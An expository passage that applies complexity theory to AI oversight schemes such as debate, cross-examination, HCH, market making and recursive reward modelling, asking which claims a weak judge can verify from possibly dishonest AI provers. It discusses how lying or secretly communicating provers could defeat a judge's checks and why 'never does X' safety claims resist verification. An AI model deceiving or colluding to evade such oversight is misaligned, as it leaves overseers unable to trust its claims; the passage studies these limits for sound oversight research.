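Barnes and colleagues rule out such secrets by assuming that the debaters are copies of one model and that each knows everything the other knows. If the liar's answers vary, the honest debater is supposed to know how likely each answer is. A commenter on the write-up doubted that copies would share all their knowledge, since two identical players given separate puzzles would each work on their own and not know what the other had found. The reply was that the debaters could share the model's activations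 (the intermediate results of its calculations) as well as its weights, so that developers would in effect consult a single model twice.

Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose if they show different moves and have no secret way to agree on one. A team that settles on a move loses to opponents who know it. If both teammates choose at random, they show different moves two times out of three. An honest Alice doesn't have this problem, because she can win with an assignment that Bob knows in full. But a cheating Alice has a reason to keep changing her assignment, and Bob has to keep up with her. Barnes and colleagues worry that this could make training unstable.

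### Two provers who cannot talk to each other

In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems that a judge can settle with a multi-prover interactive proof. In such a proof, the judge questions two or more provers who may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start. All the provers want the judge to accept, and all may be lying, so the judge has no opponent to point out flaws.

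Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP∗=RE*, use a problem about networks to show what isolation achieves. The goal is to colour every point of a network red or blue so that as many links as possible join points of different colours. The judge knows that the best colouring does this for either at least 90% of the links or at most 60%, and the provers claim the former. The judge picks a link at random and sends each prover one of its two ends, choosing separately for each prover. Each prover replies with a colour. The colours must match if both provers received the same point and differ if they received opposite ends.

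A single prover who saw both questions could pass every time, whatever the network looked like. But an isolated prover sees one point and doesn't know what the other prover received, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring of the whole network. In half the tests the provers receive the same point, which forces their colourings to agree almost everywhere. The other half measure how many links this colouring splits. If some colouring splits 90% of the links, honest provers pass 95% of the time. If no colouring splits more than 60%, no provers can pass more than 90% of the time. The judge reads only two bits per test, however large the network, and can repeat the test to tell the two cases apart.

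MIP is contained in NEXP because a deterministic prover's strategy is a table with one answer for every series of questions it could receive. The provers' tables are exponentially long, so together they can serve as a NEXP proof. A program can check them in exponential time by working out the result for every possible sequence of the verifier's coin tosses.

The harder part is settling succinct satisfiability without Bob. Checking clauses at random doesn't work, because the provers' assignment may make only one of the 2ⁿ clauses false. Babai, Fortnow and Lund therefore used algebra again. An honest prover extends the assignment to a polynomial, and the judge uses the sum-check protocol with one prover to test all the clauses together. In the last step, the judge needs the value of the assignment's polynomial at a few random points, which it cannot compute itself. It asks the other prover,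 who sees only the points and doesn't know what the first prover has claimed. The judge also uses a low-degree test to check that these values come from a polynomial of low degree rather than an arbitrary table. This test compares the provers' answers at random points and along random lines.

So isolation serves the same purpose as Bob in cross-examination, and the judge needn't trust either prover to be honest or skilled. But if the provers can exchange messages in secret, they can act as a single prover, and the judge can then verify only problems in PSPACE. As with one prover, the judge must be able to do algebra on the criterion of truth.

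### Checking a computation cell by cell

In succinct satisfiability, the prover has to choose an assignment, and the protocols are designed to make it stick to that choice. A prover for a problem in EXP has nothing to choose, because the program and its input determine every step of the computation.

Theorists usually describe such a history with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned at one cell. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. The history of a run is a table with an entry for every cell at every step. For a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps the table is enormous, but 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits, so a question about a single entry is short. Each entry also follows from a few entries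 one step earlier.

Hubinger (2020), in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, uses this to show that several proposals for training AI systems reach EXP. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised person who can put questions to copies of the same person, who can consult further copies in turn, and so on. Imitative amplification, in which a model M learns to imitate a human who can consult M, aims to produce something equivalent. If training succeeds perfectly, M answers as HCH would. In weak HCH, all questions and answers are ordinary text, short enough for a polynomial-time human to read. The human follows these instructions:

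- If the question is whether the machine accepts its input, ask M for the machine's state at step T, where T is a number larger than the running time on any input of that length.
- If the question is about the state and the symbol under the head at step t, ask M for the state at step t − 1 and for the symbols under and next to the head, then apply the machine's rule.
- If the question is about the symbol j cells away from the head at step t, work out from M's answers about step t − 1 which way the head moved, then ask M for the symbol that was in that cell before the move.
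- If the question is about step 0, answer from the starting position.

Cell positions are relative to the head, so nobody has to track where the head is on the tape. For example, if the head has just moved right, a cell now three places to its right was four places to its right one step earlier.

If M fits its training perfectly, its answers about step 0 are correct, so its answers about step 1, which follow from them, are also correct, and so on up to step T. Each question takes the human very little work, but the final answer depends on a chain of up to 2ⁿ steps that nobody reads. If M gives one wrong symbol at an early step, everything that depends on it may be wrong. The proof assumes perfect training, so it doesn't allow for such errors.

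Hubinger's market making uses the same table differently. One model, M, predicts the human's eventual answer, much as the price in a prediction market reflects what traders expect. Another model, Adv, receives a reward for arguments that change M's prediction. Ideally, training continues until no argument can change the prediction.

For the proof, the human accepts only arguments of a few fixed forms. In one form, Adv cites M's predictions for a few entries at step t − 1 and applies the machine's rule to derive an entry at step t. If M is right about all earlier steps but wrong about an entry at step t, Adv can earn a reward by correcting it. Adv therefore has nothing to gain only when all of M's predictions are true. To settle the original question, Adv names a step at which M predicts that the machine has stopped. In weak HCH, the human has no Adv to find this step and must calculate T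 in advance.

Two more proposals reach EXP by the same method. In approval-based amplification, the human scores M's answers instead of writing answers for M to imitate. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help the human evaluate an agent, and a reward model learns to predict these evaluations. In both cases, the human can score an answer by how close it is to the one the instructions above would produce. Hubinger's earlier *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* had placed both proposals and weak HCH at PSPACE. A commenter sketched the stronger argument, and Hubinger, who was already working on a version of it, then corrected the ranking.

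| Class reached | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market making; imitative amplification with weak HCH; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Imitative amplification with strong HCH; market making with pointers |

These are all lower bounds, so some proposals may belong in a larger class, further down the table. Debate, however, cannot go beyond PSPACE. It reaches a smaller class than weak HCH because a debate has to end within polynomially many statements, whereas M's answers can depend on exponentially many other answers.

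### What entanglement adds

Two provers who cannot talk may still share entangled particles. Measuring these particles can produce correlations that no plan agreed in advance could produce, although the provers cannot use them to send messages.

The magic square game, which Ji and colleagues use in their proof, illustrates how entanglement can help provers. The judge asks one prover to fill in a randomly chosen row of a three-by-three grid with 0s and 1s that add up to an even number, and asks the other to fill in a randomly chosen column with 0s and 1s that add up to an odd number. They win if they agree on the cell where the row and column cross. No complete grid meets all the conditions, because three even rows make the total even and three odd columns make it odd. Provers with a fixed plan therefore fail on at least one of the nine pairs of questions and win at most 8/9 of the time. Provers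 who share two pairs of entangled particles can win every time.

So isolation no longer forces provers to answer from a fixed table, and dishonest provers may pass a test that was sound against unentangled ones. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) describes how entangled provers can win some games more often than they "rightfully should". But honest provers can use entanglement too, which lets the judge set them harder tasks.

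MIP∗ is the class of problems that a judge can settle by exchanging ordinary messages with isolated provers who may share entanglement. For a long time, its only known upper bound was RE. To confirm that provers can win a game, a program can try strategies with more and more entanglement until it finds a good one. If there is none, the program may search forever, because nobody knew a limit on how much entanglement could help. *The Connes Embedding Problem* calls this upper bound "seemingly silly", but Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that it is exact, so MIP∗ = RE. A polynomial-time judge can therefore verify that a program eventually stops, however long the program runs.

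### Compressing the judge's work

The proof depends on a method for compressing a game in which the judge needs about 2ⁿ steps into one in which the judge needs only polynomially many steps in n. If the provers can always win the long game, they can always win the short one, and if they can win the long game at most half the time, the same is true of the short one.

In the long game, even the questions are too long for the new judge to write. The provers must instead generate their own questions by measuring their entangled particles, which Ji and colleagues call introspection. Neither prover is allowed to know the other's question, so the judge needs a way to detect cheating. Measuring one property of a quantum particle destroys information about certain others, and the judge can use short test questions to check that each prover has made the measurements that keep it from knowing what it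 should not. The low-degree test is part of this check.

The answers are also too long, so the provers compute whether the original judge would have accepted them and give the new judge an encoded proof that it would have. The new judge reads only a few places in this proof. These changes make cheating easier, so the judge compensates by playing many copies of the game at once.

Ji and colleagues apply compression repeatedly to check whether a program P stops. In a series of judges, judge n runs P for n steps and accepts if it stops. Otherwise, judge n plays the compressed version of the game that judge 2ⁿ would play, and judge 2ⁿ follows the same rule. Suppose P stops after 10³⁰⁰ steps. Judge 10 doesn't see it stop, and neither does judge 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Judge 2¹⁰²⁴, which is about 10³⁰⁸, would accept after seeing P stop, so the provers can always win that judge's game. Because compression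 preserves this, they can also win the games of judge 1,024 and judge 10, the only judge that has to exist.

If P never stops, each judge passes the decision to the next without end. Ji and colleagues show that every compression raises how much entanglement the provers need to win more than half the time. In an endless series, no finite amount is enough, so the provers win at most half the time.

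*MIPco=coRE* (2025) gives an alternative proof that needs only compression and the program that searches for good strategies, without keeping track of entanglement. In outline, each judge also runs this search on the original game and rejects if the search succeeds before P stops. Suppose P never stops and the provers could win the original game more than half the time. The search would eventually succeed, so some judge further along the series would always reject. Compression would then imply, step by step back to the original game, that the provers could not win it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. By the same argument, the search cannot succeed before P stops, so if P does stop, the provers can always win.

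The first version of this long proof relied on an earlier low-degree test whose analysis had a gap. The researchers replaced that test with a weaker one that still suffices for the proof. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents under human supervision produced a Lean proof that the replacement is sound against entangled provers. The Lean proof took 63 days and 126,367 lines of code. The work corrected two conditions in the published theorem and several error bounds. Vidick has since built on it to complete a computer-checked proof of the full MIP∗ = RE theorem.

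The RE result also depends on how isolation is defined mathematically. Ji and colleagues give each prover a separate quantum system. In another model, the provers may share one infinite system, as long as the order of their measurements doesn't matter. *MIPco=coRE* proves that the class for this model is coRE, where a program can confirm every "no" but may run forever on a "yes".

The judge's work stays small in MIP∗, but honest provers have to do more work the longer the program P runs before it stops. They also cannot convince the judge that a program will never stop. If they fail the test, the judge doesn't know whether the claim was false or the provers played badly.

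### Pointers to text of unlimited size

Hubinger goes beyond NEXP without quantum physics by letting the human handle text without reading it. In strong HCH, questions and answers may contain pointers, which link to documents of any length that may themselves contain pointers. The human can then represent a Turing machine's tape as two chains of cells joined by pointers, running left and right from the head. To carry out a step, the human needs only the machine's state, the symbol under the head and the nearest cell in each chain, and then asks M for the result from the new position onwards. Each step takes the same amount of work however long the tape grows, so the proof no longer requires a limit on time or memory.

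Hubinger concludes that strong HCH and market making with pointers both reach R. The proof covers only machines that always stop, because it works backwards from the last step. M is right about positions in which the machine is about to stop, so it is also right about positions one step earlier, and so on. If the machine never stops, the human repeats M's answer about the next position at every step, so M could answer "accept" every time and still fit its training perfectly.

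UK AISI claims that a different scheme reaches RE. In this scheme, two provers compete and use pointers, an idea UK AISI credits to Christiano. Alice claims that a program stops and commits to a table of its entire run, which may be arbitrarily large. The debaters and the judge can pass each other pointers to places in the table and move a pointer to a neighbouring place, and the others can verify the move. If the program stops, Alice can commit to the true table, and Bob has no error to point to. If it never stops, any finite table that ends with the program stopping must contain a wrong step, and Bob points to it. This works for RE because Alice has to present a finished run, whereas Hubinger's M has to answer yes or no even when the run never ends. The two claims are compatible because R lies within RE and Hubinger proves only lower bounds.

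Irving doubts that "market making = R" is the right theorem. He thinks a useful model of market making has to include practical obstacles that Hubinger's leaves out, in particular the limited amount of data that humans can supply. He expects market making to reach a smaller class in such a model, although he has no formal version of this argument. He still considers the scheme interesting, and suggests that a theorem about a smaller class might be more useful.

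If the table has unlimited size, a cell's address can be too long for the judge to read, so the judge has to trust whatever mechanism moves the pointers. A related problem is that no real computer has an unlimited internal state, which is why UK AISI calls its own scheme "very silly."

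## Questions above each ceiling

Debate can settle problems only up to PSPACE, and isolated provers only up to NEXP. Hierarchy theorems prove that some solvable problems lie above these ceilings. They show that programs with enough extra time or memory can solve problems that no program without the extra can solve. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first such theorem in a 1965 paper that also gave the field its name, as Computational Complexity's *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026) recounts.

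### What extra time and memory make possible

The proof uses diagonalisation, which constructs a problem that every program of some kind gets wrong on at least one input. To separate P from EXP, let the input be the code of a program e followed by any number of filler symbols, and let n be the total length. A program H runs e on this input for 2ⁿ steps. If e answers yes in that time, H answers no. Otherwise H answers yes. H needs only exponential time, so the problem it solves is in EXP.

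Suppose a polynomial-time program D solved the same problem. On a short input, D might need more than 2ⁿ steps, so H would cut it off before it answered. But 2ⁿ eventually overtakes every polynomial, so D finishes in time if enough filler follows its code. H then gives the opposite of D's answer, so D is wrong about that input. *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) carries out this argument for a much wider family of computers, whose basic operations may include some that no ordinary program could compute.

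The same construction with memory instead of time gives a problem that can be solved in exponential memory but not in polynomial memory. The hardest problems in EXPSPACE, the class for exponential memory, therefore lie outside PSPACE. In 1972, Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer found a natural example, which is deciding whether two text-search patterns match exactly the same strings. The patterns are built from letters and symbols for "or", "any number of times" and "twice". A debate with a polynomial-time judging rule cannot settle this for all pairs of patterns.

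Reversing the answer is harder for NEXP. A program can confirm a yes by checking one proof, but to give the opposite answer it must confirm that no proof exists. One way to avoid this problem is to suppose that NEXP contains every problem whose "yes" answers have proofs of doubly exponential length, about 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Adding filler to the inputs then shows that triply exponential proofs could also be shortened to exponential ones. A program can try all proofs of exponential length in doubly exponential time, so every problem solvable in triply exponential time would be solvable in doubly exponential time. This contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

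Isolated provers therefore cannot settle the tiling problem for a square floor with sides of 2^(2ⁿ) tiles and the first tile fixed. Cross-examination probably reaches somewhat beyond NEXP.

### Whether cross-examination decides more than debate

Hierarchy theorems compare one time limit with another, or one memory limit with another. Separating PSPACE from EXP requires comparing memory with time, and the construction above fails there because H would have to run every polynomial-memory program to the end. A program with n³ bits of memory can run for about 2 to the power n³ steps, and one with n⁴ bits can run for far longer. For any exponential time limit on H, some polynomial-memory program runs longer than H can.

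Nobody has proved that PSPACE is smaller than EXP, or even than NEXP, so it is unproved that cross-examination can decide anything that plain debate cannot. But NP is provably smaller than NEXP, and PSPACE lies between them. So either debate can decide problems that a single written argument cannot, or cross-examination can decide problems that debate cannot, and most theorists believe both are true.

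The AI-generated results of 2026 have not changed this. Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) still described PSPACE ≠ NEXP as a belief in October, the day after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Earlier that year, *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) considered the possibility that current techniques cannot separate PSPACE even from EXPH, which contains NEXP.

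The November proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these may be much weaker than ordinary logic circuits. Testing whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero is easy, because evaluating it at a random point almost always gives the answer, whereas testing whether a logic circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete (as hard as any problem in NP), even for circuits only two layers deep. He concludes that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

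Some recent theorems relate time to memory, but they show that fewer resources are enough. The blog's *year in review 2025* highlights Ryan Williams's proof that a program running for t steps needs only about √t memory. For 2ⁿ steps that is about 2 to the power n/2, which is still exponential, whereas PSPACE would equal EXP only if polynomial memory were always enough. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) bounds memory by t/√(log t) for programs that guess a proof and check it in t steps. This bound is also exponential when t = 2ⁿ.

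The corresponding question about time is whether EXP equals NEXP. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, show that an ordinary program can simulate t steps of guessing in about 2^(t/√(log t)) steps. With t = 2ⁿ, that is still close to doubly exponential, whereas EXP = NEXP would require single exponential time. Even if EXP = NEXP, an honest Alice might not benefit. *Unitary complexity in polynomial space* (2026) points out that a program able to decide in exponential time whether a proof exists might still be unable to find one in that time. The usual search builds the proof piece by piece and would have to decide whether exponentially long partial proofs can be completed.

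A proof of EXP ≠ NEXP would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, padding the inputs would show that EXP equals NEXP. Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Aaronson wrote in late November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he felt for the first time that one was not far off. A week later, Fortnow predicted in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he would not live to see one, by human or machine, because nobody has a good approach. Proving P ≠ NP would not by itself separate PSPACE from NEXP.

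### Programs that never stop

Entangled provers can convince a verifier of any true claim in RE, including that a program eventually stops. Claims that a program never stops are outside RE, as diagonalisation proves.

Suppose a program C could confirm every true claim that a program runs forever on a given input. C would stop if the program runs forever on that input, and would run forever if the program stops. We could then write a program D that reads the code of any program p, uses C to check whether p runs forever when given its own code as input, and stops exactly when C does.

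When D reads its own code, it either stops or runs forever. If D stops, C has confirmed that D runs forever, which is false. If D runs forever, C has failed to confirm a true claim. C fails in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Since MIP∗ = RE, no polynomial-time judge can use entangled provers to establish in general that programs never stop. Provers who share one infinite quantum system could establish this, but for some programs no finite amount of entanglement is enough. This matters for oversight because safety claims tend to say that a program will never do something. Provers limited to RE can convince the judge that a program will eventually misbehave, but they can't in general convince it that a program never will.

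The same difficulty applies to behaviours other than stopping. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P with its output switched off and then performs some other action X. Q does X exactly when P stops, so anyone who could always confirm that Q never does X could also confirm that P never stops.

Rice's theorem generalises this to any property of what programs output on their inputs, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. To prove this, suppose a program with no output lacks the property, and make Q behave like a program that has it once P stops. Q outputs nothing if P never stops, so Q has the property exactly when P stops. If a program with no output has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself,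 such as its length, or what a program does in its first thousand steps.

Some claims are harder still. "This program stops" means that there is a step at which it stops, and "this program never does X" means that at every step it does something other than X. Each needs one quantifier over numbers of any size. "This program eventually answers every request" needs two, because for every request there must be a step by which the program has answered it. "This program will one day stop making this mistake for good" also needs two, in the opposite order. No finite record of a run could confirm or refute either of these last two claims.

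These claims belong to the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which has the same structure as the polynomial hierarchy but doesn't limit the size of the numbers. Theorists have proved that each level of the arithmetical hierarchy is larger than the one below. The diagonal argument still works if every program can consult an oracle that decides whether ordinary programs stop, and it works again at each higher level.

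### Sorting claims about AI systems

The table sorts some claims that an overseer might want to check by complexity class. The classes coNP and coRE are NP and RE with "yes" and "no" swapped, so every "no" has a short proof in coNP, and a program can confirm every "no" in coRE.

| Claim | Class | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No input of length n makes this circuit output X | coNP | One input that produces X |
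| This plan can succeed against every sequence of replies | PSPACE | A strategy for the opponent, possibly too large to write out |
| This program, run without limit, does X at some point | RE | In general, nothing that a program can check |
| This program, run without limit, never does X | coRE, outside RE | The record of a run that ends in X |
| This program eventually answers every request | Second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, outside RE and coRE | An unanswered request, with proof that no answer will ever come |

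The circuit claim is among the hardest in coNP, because the claim that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment is a special case of it. A debate can settle the circuit claim with one statement from Bob. If he produces a bad input, the judge runs the circuit on it once to check. If he produces nothing, the judge accepts the claim, which again relies on optimal play.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has made some coNP claims easier to check than theorists expected. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm is for satisfiability with short clauses and doesn't improve on existing methods for many other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Rewriting a circuit as short clauses adds roughly one variable per gate, so trying every input is still faster for a circuit with far more gates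 than inputs.

The claim that the plan works belongs in PSPACE only if the plan leaves some moves open. Suppose it fixes the first step of a negotiation and lets the negotiator choose each later step after hearing the reply. The claim is then a quantified formula, in which there is a good next step for every reply, and so on to the end. If the plan is instead a polynomial-time program that specifies the response to every reply, the claim is in coNP, because one losing sequence of replies refutes it. In both cases the number of replies must be polynomial. With no limit on the length of the contest, the problem can rise to EXP, as it does for chess on large boards.

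### Setting a deadline

One reply to undecidability is that a guarantee only needs to cover a finite number of steps. The claim "This program does not do X within T steps" is decidable for any T, since someone can run the program for T steps and check. But the time this takes depends on T, and the claim's complexity class depends on how it expresses T.

The deadline T is part of the input, so the way it is written affects the input's length. If T is written as a row of T tally marks, reading the claim takes about as long as running the program. If T is written in ordinary digits, each extra digit allows a run ten times longer, so a deadline of 10¹⁰⁰ steps takes only 101 digits to write.

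| What the claim covers | How large T is | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One given input | Polynomial, or written in tally marks | P |
| Every input of length n | Polynomial, or written in tally marks | coNP |
| One given input, for a program with polynomial memory | Exponential, written in digits | PSPACE |
| One given input, or every input of length n | Exponential, written in digits | EXP |
| Every possible stream of new inputs arriving during the run | Exponential, written in digits | coNEXP |
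| One given input | Doubly exponential, written as a formula | Doubly exponential time |

With a polynomial deadline, the reply succeeds, and for a single input the judge doesn't need a prover. With an exponential deadline, the question for a single input is as hard as any in EXP. Because P ≠ EXP, the judge provably cannot answer all such questions alone, and if PSPACE ≠ EXP, as most theorists believe, debate can't settle them all either. Cross-examining isolated provers can settle them, and it also works for the stream of inputs, where a counterexample may be exponentially long. With a doubly exponential deadline, debate provably cannot settle every question. Cross-examination is conjectured to fail too, but nobody has proved that NEXP is smaller than doubly exponential time.

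Limited memory can make a deadline unnecessary. A program with m bits of memory and no new input has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must repeat a state and then loop forever. "Never" therefore means the same as "not in the first 2ᵐ steps", and the halving debate can settle the claim. But for a computer with a terabyte of memory, the debate would take about eight trillion rounds, and Alice would have to write out a terabyte in each one. The limit also may not apply to a program that can store data on other machines.

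A deadline also weakens the claim. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, a one-year guarantee covers about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps. A program that waits for a year and then does X satisfies that guarantee, so the overseer has to check again before each new period.

### Proving it for one program

A second reply is that undecidability only rules out a method that works for every program. A particular program may have a short proof that it never does X, and a polynomial-time judge can check that proof without help. For example, a program that starts a counter at 0 and adds 2 forever never displays an odd number, because the counter starts even and adding 2 keeps it even.

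To prove that a program never does X, its designer needs an invariant that rules X out. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For a lift, the invariant might be that the motor is off whenever the doors are open. The designer has to choose the invariant early and write each part of the program to preserve it, so that a checker can examine the parts separately. An invariant found afterwards would work equally well, but people may not be able to find one.

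No reliable proof system has a proof for every program that never stops. If one did, a computer could confirm that any such program never stops by searching through all the proofs, which would put the problem in RE. Designers can avoid the unprovable cases by using a restricted programming language, for instance one in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins. Every program in such a language stops, but the language cannot express every computation that always stops. If its programs are numbered, one computation it cannot express is to run program i on input i and add 1 to the result. This always stops, but its result on input i differs from program i's, so it cannot be any program in the list.

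Trained neural networks do not come with an invariant. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow writes that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or were supposed to work, but with neural networks they can mostly observe only inputs and outputs. A single pass through a network of fixed size is a finite circuit, so a claim about all its inputs is decidable and in coNP. Fortnow also notes that modern tools often solve practical instances of NP-complete problems, which gives some hope for particular networks. Claims can become undecidable when a program runs a network repeatedly and gives it unlimited storage.

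A designer can still put a small, provable program between the network and the outside world. If this program blocks every payment above £1,000, the proof holds whatever the network outputs, as long as payments have no other route. But the designer must be able to write a test for what the program should block. A test for the size of a payment is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one for whether a passage in a contract is misleading.

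## Oracle results: when the judge's standard can only be queried

Suppose the oracle in the contract example, O, is a lawyer who can judge any passage but cannot write out her standard as a program. The judge's program sends O a passage, encoded as 0s and 1s, and gets back 1 for "acceptable" or 0 for "not acceptable". UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* places these queries at the leaves of a tree of subquestions too large to work through in full. Some of the theorems about provers still hold when the judge has only such an oracle and others fail, depending on whether the proof uses anything about the judge's standard beyond its answers to real cases.

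### What the judge would have to ask at (5, 7)

In the sum-check example, the judge finished by evaluating g(x, y) = x + y − xy at the point (5, 7) and got 78 modulo 101. Suppose the lawyer's opinion O(x, y) replaces g, where x and y record whether a contract includes each of two optional clauses. She can judge the contract with neither clause, with either one or with both, which correspond to the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). She has no opinion at (5, 7) because no contract corresponds to that point.

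The judge can still work out a value. Only one polynomial of degree at most one in each variable matches her four answers, and its value at (5, 7) is

24·O(0, 0) − 28·O(0, 1) − 30·O(1, 0) + 35·O(1, 1).

If she rejects only the contract with neither clause, her answers match "x or y", and the formula gives −23, which is 78 modulo 101 as before. But the judge had to ask her about all four contracts, and every answer matters. If she also accepted the contract with neither clause, the value would be 1 instead of 78. With 100 optional clauses, the formula has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. A powerful enough prover could add them up, but the judge couldn't check the total. It wouldn't help if the lawyer made up numbers, because they would almost certainly not fit any polynomial of low degree.

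A theorem relativises if it stays true when the judge and the provers can all query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The proof that P is smaller than EXP relativises. It uses a program H that runs another program and reverses its answer. If the other program queries an oracle, H can send the same query and pass on the reply, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The sum-check proof doesn't relativise, because it needs values that the oracle doesn't provide.

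### Where a single prover falls short

No protocol, algebraic or not, lets a single prover reach PSPACE relative to every oracle. In a 1988 paper, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser extended the result to multiple isolated provers in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, with a short argument that also covers a single prover.

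Their problem is to decide whether the oracle answers yes to every string of n bits. It is in coNP relative to the oracle, because one string that gets a no refutes the claim. If n = 20, there are about a million strings, and suppose the judge can query at most 1,000 of them. When every answer is yes, an honest prover can convince the judge with high probability, and some string x has less than a 0.1% chance of being queried in that conversation. If the oracle's answer to x is then changed to no, the claim becomes false, but a prover who behaves as before will convince the judge almost as often, because the judge rarely queries x. Isolating several provers from one another doesn't help, since they can all behave as before.

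The number of strings of length n doubles with each extra bit, but a polynomial-time judge can make only polynomially many queries, so it can query a smaller fraction of the strings as n grows. Fortnow and colleagues build their oracle in stages, choosing answers at each stage that defeat one more judging program.

In a debate, Bob would simply name x, and the judge would query the oracle once.

Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that after he and Sipser constructed their oracle in 1986, they conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. At the time, theorists generally took opposite answers relative to different oracles as a sign that a question was very hard to settle. John Hopcroft wrote in 1984 that nobody had yet solved such a problem. In 1989, Fortnow and three others refuted the conjecture by inventing the sum-check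 protocol. He knew at once that the proof could not relativise, because the result is false relative to the oracle he and Sipser had built.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that almost every oracle defeats every judge, not just an oracle constructed to do so. A fair coin toss sets each of the oracle's answers, and the problem is to determine whether the number of n-bit strings that get a yes is odd. A program with polynomial memory can solve this by going through the strings one at a time and tracking only whether the count so far is odd or even.

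With one prover, the judge cannot reliably tell whether the count is odd or even. Changing the oracle's answer on any one string switches the count between odd and even, and the judge has probably not asked about that string. Chang and colleagues group the oracles into pairs that differ in a single answer. In almost every pair, the judge is wrong about at least one of the two. Since both are equally likely, any given judging program is wrong for at least a third of all oracles once n is large enough. The same bound holds at ever greater lengths, whatever the oracle's answers at shorter ones, so the chance that the program is right every time is at most 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 and so on, which shrinks to zero. Because judging programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the chance that at least one of them is right every time is also zero. So with probability one, a judge with a single prover cannot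 decide every problem in PSPACE relative to the oracle.

Chang and colleagues also proved that, relative to a random oracle, with probability one, isolated provers cannot prove every problem in NEXP and a single prover cannot prove even every problem in coNP. The coNP proof needs a different question, because a random oracle almost never answers yes to every string. They divide some of the strings into 2 to the power n/2 blocks of n/2 strings each, and ask whether every block contains at least one no. They chose these sizes to make both answers common, with yes the answer for about 37% of oracles.

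The comparison with NEXP is complicated because a program with exponential time can send the oracle exponentially long questions, which a polynomial-time judge could not write down. Fortnow considers the usual rules for oracle access "almost surely the wrong" ones for isolated provers. But he notes that even if the judge may ask such long questions, there is still an oracle for which isolated provers have no working protocol for some coNP problem, so their failure doesn't depend on the length of the questions.

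One prover can reach PSPACE for every oracle if the judge accepts a tiny gap between the probabilities of passing an honest prover and a liar. Chang and colleagues modify the halving debate so that a coin, instead of Bob, picks which half to dispute. At the end, the judge checks a single step, querying the oracle if necessary. An honest prover always passes. With q tosses, a liar fails with probability at least 1/2^q, since at least one sequence of tosses leads to a false step. For q = 100, the judge would have to repeat the conversation about 2^100 times to have a good chance of catching the liar. Sum-check raises this chance to near certainty, but it needs algebra to do so.

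### Why an opponent restores the power

Suppose Alice claims to have a draft contract that the lawyer would accept whatever amendment the other side made, or in symbols, ∃x ∀y O(x, y). Alice writes the draft x, Bob writes an amendment y, and the judge asks the lawyer whether she accepts the amended contract. Every variable is 0 or 1 by the end of the debate, so the question is always about a real contract. It makes no difference how the lawyer reaches her answer.

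Debate equals PSPACE relative to every oracle, because both parts of the general proof still hold when oracle queries are allowed. The first part shows that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. It requires quantified formulas to remain the hardest problems in PSPACE when their clauses can contain oracle queries, which Fortnow shows by adapting a proof by Goldsmith and Joseph. The second part shows that debate can solve only problems in PSPACE. It holds because a program with polynomial memory can still search the tree of possible debates, querying the oracle when it reaches a leaf.

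Cross-examination keeps its power for the same reason. The short program that outputs the clauses may now query the oracle, but each copy of Alice still gives the value of one variable, and the judge still checks one clause. In the pointer scheme for RE, the judge checks one computation step, which may include an oracle query.

In 2025, UK AISI compared the provers needed to reach each class with and without an oracle:

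| Class | If the judge's standard is a known program | If the judge can only query the standard |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two isolated provers who share entangled particles | Two competing provers, with pointers into a table of any size |

The results in the middle column allow for all the provers to be lying. Those in the right-hand column depend on an opponent who plays well enough to expose a lie, so a judge who can only query the standard loses the protection that an interactive proof gives against dishonest provers. UK AISI calls relying on such an opponent a much stronger assumption than the one behind isolated provers.

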